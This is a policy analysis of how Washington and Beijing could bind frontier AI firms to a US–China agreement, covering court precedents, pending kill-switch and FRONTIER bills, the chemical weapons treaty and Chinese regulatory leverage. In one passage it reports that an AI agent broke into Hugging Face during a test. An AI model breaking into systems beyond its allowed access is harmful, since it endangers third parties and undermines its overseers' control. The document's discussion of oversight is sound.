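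A **sole executive agreement** rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as the power to recognise foreign governments. It binds the United States internationally, but its effect at home is narrow and disputed. Presidents also make agreements that they can carry out under existing statutes. The statute then binds the companies, and the agreement is only the president's reason for using it.

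A **non-binding pledge** creates no legal duties. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was one, and the parallel statements that Washington and Beijing published in September 2026 also appear to be non-binding. Federal law now requires the executive branch to report important non-binding instruments to Congress, but Congress does not vote on them.

The form of a US pledge matters a good deal to Beijing, which will want to know how seriously to take it, but matters less to a company. A pledge that the Commerce Department carries out under an existing statute can bind OpenAI, while a treaty that 67 senators approved might not.

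### What the courts have let presidents do

The leading case on presidential power over private industry is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which did not involve a foreign agreement. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman the power to seize the mills. The Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking property at the time, but the government had found it too slow and had not used it.

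Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in that case, which sorts presidential actions into three groups. A president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorisation. When Congress has said nothing, he is in a "zone of twilight" where the answer depends on circumstances. His power is weakest when he acts against Congress's will. Truman's action fell into the last group, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and had decided against it.

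A president who capped AI training on his own authority would probably be acting in the "zone of twilight" today, because Congress has neither granted the power nor clearly refused it. That could change quickly, since a bill now before the House would make the procedure it sets out the only lawful way for a president to stop a dangerous model.

The precedent that most helps presidents is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter had agreed to move Americans' lawsuits against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal and to return Iranian assets held in the United States. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, was suing Iran for more than $3 million and had obtained court orders freezing Iranian property. The Supreme Court upheld the deal within six months of its signing, so the company lost those orders and could not pursue its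 suit in an American court.

The Court held that IEEPA, the emergency economic powers act, authorised the president to cancel the freezing orders and transfer the assets. IEEPA did not authorise him to suspend the lawsuits, but the Court allowed the suspension because presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign states since 1799 and Congress had long accepted the practice.

A president could cite *Dames & Moore* to show that an executive agreement can take something valuable from an American company. But Carter took away a claim against a foreign government and did not tell the company how to run its business. Presidents also have no long history of limiting private research under foreign agreements without objection from Congress.

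The Court again sided with the president in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), this time against a state. California required insurers to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs. President Bill Clinton had meanwhile agreed with Germany on a compensation fund and promised to try to keep American states from interfering with it. The Court struck down California's law 5–4 because it conflicted with the president's foreign policy, even though the agreement did not expressly override state law.

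*Garamendi* could help a president displace state AI laws that interfered with a deal with China. California, New York and Illinois all have laws or bills on the safety of frontier models, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill that would displace those measures. But displacing a state law only removes duties from a company, and the president would still need a federal law to impose new ones.

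The case that most weakens the president's side is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required it to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his conviction and those of 50 other Mexicans. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to follow the ruling, but Texas refused.

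The Supreme Court ruled for Texas, 6–3. It held that the treaties behind the international ruling were not self-executing, so American courts did not have to apply the ruling as law. It also held that Bush could not change that with a memorandum, because turning such a treaty into domestic law is up to Congress. Chief Justice John Roberts put Bush's order in Jackson's weakest group because the Senate had approved the treaties on the understanding that they would not automatically become domestic law. He read *Dames & Moore* and *Garamendi* as cases about settling claims and did not extend them to Bush's order. Congress passed no statute, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

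*Medellín* is a clear example of involuntary defection. Everyone agreed that the United States had an international duty, and the president tried to honour it, but he could not make Texas comply. A laboratory that ignored a training cap could make the same argument as Texas, and would have an advantage over it because companies have constitutional rights of their own.

A separate problem is that an AI agreement would have to change over time. Scher and colleagues expect the parties to adjust their computing limits as algorithms improve, which makes sense because a model trained with 10^24 operations in 2030 may be far more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, works in a similar way. Its members meet regularly and decide, among other things, how much of the pesticide methyl bromide each country may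 still produce for uses that have no good substitute.

In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency, arguing that it had allowed more methyl bromide than decisions by the Montreal Protocol's member countries permitted. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim. The member countries had made the decisions after the United States ratified the treaty, and neither the Senate nor Congress as a whole had voted on them. The court reasoned that if such decisions automatically became law, an international body would be making rules for Americans, which would raise serious constitutional doubts. It therefore treated the decisions as political commitments that governments could press each other to honor but US courts could not enforce.

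If a US–China committee lowered a training limit from 10^26 operations to 10^25, an American company could cite this ruling and keep following the old limit. Congress can avoid this problem by authorizing an American agency in advance to write each new limit into a regulation. The wording of that authorization would matter, as one of the pending bills illustrates.

### The tariff ruling and major questions

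Even when a president can point to a statute, courts may require unusually clear wording. Under the major questions doctrine, judges do not read vague language as giving the executive branch a power of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to block President Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt under a law that let officials "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency.

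The doctrine came up again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" importation. The Court held 6–3 that this wording does not authorize tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

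Several parts of the ruling help those who want Congress to act first. Roberts counted against Trump the fact that no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly half a century. No president has used the Defense Production Act to limit AI training either. The Court ruled against the tariffs even though the government said that foreign agreements reached in reliance on them could be worth $15 trillion. Six justices also described *Dames & Moore* as "exceedingly narrow", which makes it harder to base a general power on that case.

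But only three of those six justices, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters, led by Brett Kavanaugh, would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs at all. Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes, quoting Robert Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, but he left open whether such an exception could cover other powers.

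So no majority has yet used the doctrine against a president carrying out a foreign agreement. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine looks more tenuous after the ruling. A president's lawyers could add that the U.S. Supreme Court treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as ordinary uses of IEEPA. A ban on selling a model abroad is much closer to those uses than a tax is.

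However, a company could challenge a training cap without the doctrine. Kagan's approach also starts with the statute's words, and none of the laws a president might use mentions limits on the computing used to train a model. The tariff ruling therefore threatens a training cap far more than it threatens an incident notice, which rests on an explicit power to demand information.

### Claims a firm could raise about speech and property

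Frontier firms could also argue that a duty violates their constitutional rights, whether it comes from a statute or a presidential order. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot free the government from the Constitution's limits, so those limits would still apply under an agreement with Beijing.

Free speech is the firms' best argument against a pre-release hold, as it was against the export rules on encryption software in the 1990s. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would harm national security. A company that wanted to post its model's weights would argue that a thirty-day hold is the same kind of restraint. The government would reply that the delay is short and applies regardless of the model's output. This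 reply is reasonable for a hold that depends only on computing power, but it would fail if officials used the hold to change the opinions in a model's output. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly demand such changes as a condition of release.

The research bans in Scher and colleagues' model agreement would be the hardest part to defend. They would restrict inquiry by forbidding people to study certain algorithms or publish their findings, whereas a limit on the size of training runs restricts what a company does with its machines. University researchers would have at least as good a case against the bans as companies would.

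An incident notice also compels speech, but courts usually accept this kind, since companies already report accidents, emissions and data breaches. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and similar content. Requiring a company to disclose that its model broke into a server should be legally safer than requiring its opinion on a controversial subject.

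Property claims would matter most for inspections and for reports that go to Beijing. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. The Court made an exception for ordinary health and safety inspections, but a company would argue that the exception does not cover a Chinese official inspecting its data centre. Companies can also insist on a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment protects business premises against unreasonable searches.

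Most of these claims would delay an agreement and make it more expensive, but would not block it. The usual remedy for taking property is payment. Congress can also write rules on warrants, confidentiality and compensation, as it did for the chemical industry.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, because many ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas also have peaceful uses. Like a cap on AI training, it subjects private companies to intrusive oversight even though most of them are doing nothing wrong.

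| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1993 | The United States signs the convention |
| April 1997 | The Senate approves it by 74–26; the United States ratifies it the next day |
| May 1997 | Members' declarations, including those on their chemical industries, fall due |
| June 1998 | President Clinton vetoes a bill that contains the implementing act |
| October 1998 | The implementing act becomes law |
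| December 1999 | The Commerce Department issues rules for companies |
| May 2000 | International inspectors first visit private American plants |

Inspectors therefore reached American companies about three years after ratification and seven years after signature. In the meantime they were visiting plants in other countries, and the United States was breaching its duty to declare its own plants. The executive branch did not try to run the inspections without a statute. It had no general power to make a chemical company admit foreign officials, or to punish one that refused.

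The 1998 act supplied both powers. It set civil and criminal penalties, required a warrant if a company did not consent to an inspection, and protected confidential business information. The act also lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Any other member could cite those exceptions to justify its own. In Putnam's terms, Congress was still adjusting the deal at Level II a year and a half after the United States ratified it.

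The difficulty of the subject caused only part of the delay. Congress had put the implementing act into a bill that imposed sanctions over Iran's missile programme, and Clinton vetoed the whole bill because he objected to the sanctions. An AI statute could easily be delayed by a similar fight over China.

Moreover, the chemical industry's main trade association supported ratification, partly because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. If the process took three years with the industry's support, a training cap that OpenAI and Google opposed could take longer. Developers might release several new generations of frontier models before the first inspection.

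### The bills before Congress

Four proposals in the current Congress would give the government new powers over frontier AI. The table shows their position in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Stage | Who could order what | International agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | House Homeland Security Committee | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | Not mentioned |
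| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House committees; sponsors have outlined a revision | The commerce secretary could suspend work on, or use of, a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | No power to carry them out |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January; the Senate does not appear to have voted | The Commerce Department could require licences for foreigners' remote use of controlled technology | A unilateral export control |
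| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced in September | A new agency could enforce a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Directs the United States to seek them |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems. After an incident, Homeland Security could order a proportionate response and send inspectors to check that the company had obeyed. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while it waited.

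The bill would supply most of the domestic half of an incident notice. It would not support a pre-release hold, because its emergency power applies only after something has gone wrong. It also covers only incidents outside structured tests and systems that a company offers to others. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, that attack began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. Beijing would certainly want to hear about such an attack, but the company might not have to report it even to Washington.

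The FRONTIER Act (2026), also in the U.S. House of Representatives, is broader. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report loss of control, stolen weights and other critical incidents to a new Commerce Department official. The largest companies would also have to hire licensed outside assessors.

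The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is broader than the one in the Kill Switch Act, because it covers development and internal use and does not require a prior incident. The commerce secretary would have to find an imminent risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Wilful violations could bring up to 10 years in prison.

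The secretary would need to make this finding about a particular model, which is a problem for an agreement with China. A standard hold or a training cap applies to every model of a certain kind, whether or not anyone has shown it to be dangerous. The secretary could not stop a training run just because the United States had promised China that it would not happen.

The FRONTIER Act could leave a president with less power than he has now. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could authorise such a restriction only if they expressly referred to that procedure. A president who used export controls to stop a dangerous release would be acting against Congress's will, the weakest position in Jackson's scheme. He might argue that he was honouring an agreement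 rather than responding to an imminent risk, but a company would answer that the agreement exists because of such risks.

A smaller potential problem is that the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it. If an agreement set a limit of 10^24, as Scher and colleagues propose, Congress would have to vote again before the act's duties could apply to models of that size. *NRDC v. EPA* makes it important to provide for such adjustments in advance.

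The sponsors are still changing the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, such as incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would allow more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that the new text had not been released.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether remote use of controlled technology counts as an export. Its main target is Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. It could also help Washington enforce a hold on foreign access to American models. Like existing export law, it would not cover training within the United States.

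Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act deals directly with international agreements. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September that they would introduce it, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. It is unclear whether they have since done so. The act would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban could lose their legal existence, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

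*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Many people would say that models already on sale meet that definition, so the ban could reach much further than its name suggests. The bill would bind American firms whether or not China agreed to anything, and would make it US policy to seek agreements that stop superintelligence everywhere. A president would have about as strong a statute as he could want to show Beijing, but little left to trade, because the United States would already have stopped.

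Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a narrower measure in an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text is in the Congressional Record for 13 July 2026, which lists it as lying on the table, meaning that the Senate had received it but not taken it up. The amendment would exempt companies from antitrust law when they jointly delayed or limited the training or release of AI to reduce serious security risks, provided they told the attorney general beforehand. The risks it lists include secret AI development by China and certain other countries to "evade detection or verification". Like section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the amendment would not require any laboratory to take part.

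No bill in the table directs an agency to carry out any agreement the United States has made with another country. The act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention did, because Congress had a treaty text to implement. In 2026 there is only a dialogue and an incident channel, and legislators have been responding to domestic events such as the Hugging Face attack.

### The reply from the president's side

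Congress may not act in time. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had reached no consensus on a federal framework for AI. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to start again. He will then be part of the Democratic leadership that sets the House's agenda, which should improve the bill's chances. Public opinion may help too. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. But they also argue that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified, which are the details that legislators take longest to settle.

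Presidents have also carried out many agreements under statutes Congress had already passed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, is not legally binding. When its members agree to control a new item, the Commerce Department usually adds it to the American list under existing export law, and companies then need a licence to export it. In 2013 the United States joined the Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury pollution, without seeking the Senate's approval, because the government judged that existing laws already let it comply.

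The Montreal Protocol is the best example for this side of the argument, despite what the court later said about decisions by the protocol's members. The United States ratified it in April 1988, and it was binding private producers within months. That August, the Environmental Protection Agency limited American companies' production of ozone-damaging gases, using a section of the Clean Air Act that Congress had passed in 1977, a decade before the protocol existed. Congress then gave the system a firmer legal basis with a fuller law in 1990.

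Supporters of congressional action can accept all these examples, because in each one the duty came from an American statute. The 1977 law let the agency regulate any substance that might reasonably be expected to harm the ozone layer. Existing statutes could likewise support an incident notice and perhaps part of a pre-release hold, but a training cap would need new legislation from Congress.

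## The view that Beijing can make its AI firms comply

China would also need a new rule to cap AI training, but its leaders could issue one without the risk of losing a vote or a lawsuit. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries told companies to register exports of 23 kinds of AI technology, starting the same day. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October.

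People who expect Beijing to carry out the agreements it signs regard compliance by its AI firms as normal. Chinese officials control a company's licences, its dealings with foreign investors and its founders' freedom to travel, so a company that defies them risks its whole business. In the best-known disputes since 2020, the company gave in.

### From the party leadership to a company

The Communist Party has authority over the Chinese state, and its leaders set policy through party commissions. Xi Jinping chairs the commission for cyberspace. The commission's office and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) are a single organisation, which uses one name for party business and the other for government business. A company contacted by the CAC is therefore dealing with both its regulator and the staff of Xi's commission.

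Several ministries share the work. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, hosts the office that reviews foreign takeovers. The Ministry of Commerce licenses technology exports, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises telecoms companies. These bodies also compete for influence. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy, the order in which agencies sign a regulation is one measure of their rank. The Cyberspace Administration of China signed the 2023 rules on generative AI first, the NDRC second and five other bodies after them.

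Officials can publish a rule, but they often prefer to instruct a company by telephone or in a meeting, a practice known as window guidance. They can also summon executives for a formal talk about what the company must correct. Local regulators handle much of the routine work. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, so it files its paperwork with Zhejiang province's cyberspace office, which passes it on to Beijing.

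Large companies often learn of a rule before it is published. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The commerce ministry's October draft then did not restrict online access, and the ministry said in published answers to reporters that it had consulted the main companies beforehand. In Putnam's terms, part of the Level II bargaining takes place in private before the government commits itself. Companies that have already been heard are less likely to resist afterwards.

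### Courts, legislature and press

Chinese companies can sue government agencies, and they sometimes win cases over a local fine or a lost permit. But the Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits against regulations of general application and against acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. The courts also answer to party committees, so a judge who overturned a decision of the top leadership would be overruling the organisation that controls his or her career. In some fields the law allows no appeal at all. Under the Foreign Investment Law, which took effect in 2020, the result of a security review is final.

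The National People's Congress, China's legislature, has never voted down a government bill in full session. Its Standing Committee, which usually meets every two months, passes most laws and ratifies important treaties. The leadership often doesn't need a new law, because ministries can issue binding rules themselves.

China began implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention sooner than the United States did. Its State Council issued rules for the chemical industry in December 1995, sixteen months before the convention took effect. Congress did not pass the American implementing act until eighteen months after the convention took effect.

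Party control of the press removes another source of resistance. Chinese companies can lobby officials quietly, and did so with some success over the 2023 rules, but they cannot campaign in the newspapers against a decision Xi has endorsed, and they have no opposition party to appeal to.

### Registration and testing of AI services

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are China's main rules for chatbots and similar products. Providers must register before launching such a service to the public in mainland China. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) explain in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the service must reflect "core socialist values". *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) lists some of the prohibited content, such as incitement to subvert state power and material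 that damages the national image.

A company first tests its own system under the technical standard TC260-003. It must sample 4,000 items from each collection of training data and reject the collection if more than 5 percent contain what the standard calls "illegal and negative" information. It must also write at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. The company sends the results and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial cyberspace office, where officials then question the model themselves. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services.

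The measures also require a provider to explain its algorithm if officials ask, and to tell them where its training data came from and how much it used. On paper, this gives Beijing more direct information about a model's development than any current law gives Washington. But the measures do not apply to research, or to products that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without registering anything.

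The CAC's penalties come partly from the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised them, as Wang notes. The highest fine for a company rose from 1 million yuan to 10 million, or about $1.4 million, and managers can now be fined up to 1 million yuan. Alibaba takes in 10 million yuan of revenue in a few minutes, so it would worry much more about the CAC's power to suspend a service or revoke a licence. The amended law mentions AI for the first time and provides for closer monitoring of its risks, but it does not impose specific duties on developers of frontier models.

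### Influence inside the company

The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any enterprise with at least three party members, and the Company Law obliges the enterprise to support it. In a state-owned company, the **party committee** discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private company such as Alibaba, the committee has a smaller formal role, which is to promote party policy and monitor whether the company obeys the law. Its members can tell executives what party leaders want and tell party leaders what the company is planning, but the committee has no formal vote on whether to train a model.

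State investors have also bought very small **shareholdings with special rights**. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund that the CAC helped to set up, paid about 2 million yuan for 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2023 news outlets reported that a similar investor had taken 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. A state director can learn of plans early and object to them. However, both subsidiaries dealt mainly with news and entertainment, so the government learns less from these stakes about the laboratories that train the models.

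Article 7 of the **National Intelligence Law** of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work. It would be an odd basis for a safety rule because it covers only intelligence work, though Western politicians often cite it as evidence that Chinese companies must do whatever Beijing tells them. It matters to an AI agreement mainly because China's security services could use it to make a company hand over what it knows about its own models or an American rival's, and the company would have to keep the demand secret.

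### Ant Group and Didi

Ant Group, the financial company that grew out of Alibaba, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $34 billion, more than any previous listing. On 24 October its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, gave a speech criticising financial regulators. They summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. That July, regulators fined the company and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan (nearly $1 billion). By then Alibaba had also paid a $2.8 billion antitrust fine.

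The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. That July the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chairman and president 1 million yuan each. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023.

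Ant and Didi each lost far more than their fines, and the government imposed the most damaging measures within days. Neither company challenged them in court. The government eased its campaign against technology companies when the economy slowed, but founders who lived through it know that regulators can quickly undo years of planning.

In both cases, though, the government wanted something simple and easy to check. An exchange either lists a company's shares or does not, and anyone can see whether an app is still in the store.

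### Travel, chips and foreign buyers

The cases since 2025 involve AI companies directly. Most public information about the **travel limits** comes from unnamed sources. In March 2025 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify this. Beijing had long restricted travel by academics and executives at state-owned companies, but Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, pointed out that extending the restrictions so far into the private sector was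 new.

At the end of September, Bloomberg reported that the limits now covered some executives' spouses and children, even for short holidays (吳, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控*, 2026). Since 15 September, a published rule has also let officials stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). Officials do not have to tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security or an investigation (Associated Press, *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security*, 2026).

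Travel limits give the government leverage over the few people a laboratory cannot replace. Unlike a fine, which the company pays, they affect a founder personally, such as when the founder's family needs permission for a holiday. The limits are also a sign that officials worry leading researchers might not come back.

**Guidance on buying chips** comes closest, of the measures on record, to limiting AI development itself. On 31 July 2025 the CAC publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them.

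The CAC did not publish this instruction, so its exact terms are unknown. But the CAC asked companies to go without computing power they wanted in order to help Chinese chipmakers, a real sacrifice in a competitive industry and similar to the one a training cap would require. Unlike a cap, the instruction let companies train as large a model as they could on the chips they already had or could find elsewhere.

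**Review of foreign takeovers** produced the clearest official order. Manus, which makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision), started in China but moved its headquarters to Singapore. On 29 December 2025 it announced that it was joining Meta for a reported $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. On 27 April the review office at the NDRC prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives the whole decision in one sentence, without reasons.

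China ordered Meta to unwind its acquisition of Manus four months after the sale had closed. Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The deal appeared to take place outside China, because the buyer was American and the company that operated Manus was Singaporean, according to an analysis for the legal directory Chambers. Meta and Manus complied anyway. By June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August Manus told its customers that it would be independent again and would delete some of the data they had generated since the sale (China Daily, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

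Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks China's ban on Meta's takeover of Manus was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in its AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021. Nusca reports that officials had also stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China, which may explain better than the legal order why the parties complied. The case matters for an AI agreement because it suggests that a company with Chinese founders cannot escape Beijing's control by moving its headquarters abroad. It is weaker evidence of control over frontier research, since Manus built its product on other companies' models.

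**Export controls** are the newest instrument. The draft of 16 October would add the 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Public comment closed on 15 November, but the registration duty applies until the final catalogue takes effect. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which imposed the duty, covers sales and licences of the listed technology to foreign parties, including exports that had already begun. It also lets the commerce ministry extend the duty to other situations by giving notice, much as the US Commerce Department can with an "is informed" letter.

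DeepSeek and MiniMax gave up very little by registering. A company states on the form who is exporting what, to whom, for what purpose and at what price, and does not have to wait for permission. Their quick response shows that the order reached them and that they took it seriously. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an order that made them give up a product launch.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu

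Officials have different kinds of leverage over different companies. The table shows the position of three frontier firms at the start of 2026.

| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Shareholders worldwide, through a Cayman Islands company | Founders, private investors and state-backed funds |
| Funding | High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund | Profits from online shopping and cloud computing | Outside investors, including local governments |
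| Stock listing | None | New York and Hong Kong | Hong Kong, since January 2026 |
| State customers | Many agencies use its open models, often without paying it | Sells cloud services to governments and state companies | Government bodies and state companies are important buyers |
| Main source of leverage | Its founder and staff, and its supply of chips | Licences and antitrust law across many businesses | State money and contracts |

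Zhipu depends most directly on the state. It grew out of Tsinghua University, and in March 2025 alone it secured about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. An official who wanted Zhipu to delay a model could put pressure on it by mentioning its next contract, without citing any law. But some of that leverage belongs to the cities, which also want the company to grow because they have invested in it.

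Alibaba is much richer and could fund its AI work without state investment. But regulators unhappy with its models have more ways to put pressure on it, because they can act against its shops, payments and cloud services. Its foreign shareholders also depend on Beijing's tolerance. They own shares in a Cayman Islands company that controls some of the Chinese businesses through contracts, an arrangement that Chinese law has never clearly endorsed. Since the 2021 fine, Alibaba's managers have had good reason to take informal requests seriously.

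DeepSeek is the hardest of the three to pressure financially. When it released R1 in January 2025, it had taken no money from outside investors. It also gives its models away, so government offices can run them without paying DeepSeek, which leaves officials no revenue to threaten to cut off. Officials therefore have to apply pressure through people, chips and the CAC. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported that in September 2026 the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude, Anthropic's model. Such an investigation could threaten a company's service even if the company had no debts or state contracts.

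All three companies would probably obey a direct order from the top leadership. Their differences matter more when a ministry or a city makes a request, or when a company could meet a duty half-heartedly.

### Stopping a company and supervising its work

The strongest examples of Beijing's control involve stopping something, such as a share sale or a foreign takeover. Supervising technical work is harder because it requires information and resources that the power to arrest an engineer does not supply. To know whether a training run has passed an agreed limit, an official must find out which chips the company used, for how long and how efficiently. Testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid takes experts, computers and access to the model before the company adds safeguards.

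Censorship is the best evidence that Beijing can shape how companies build their models. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies in several languages, including original Chinese models and products that developers had built on them. None of the ten companies' models was completely free of official Chinese "information guidance", which includes refusing questions and steering users towards the party's account of a subject. Developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove it. Companies had evidently built the party's requirements into the models themselves, even though a filter on the finished product would have been cheaper.

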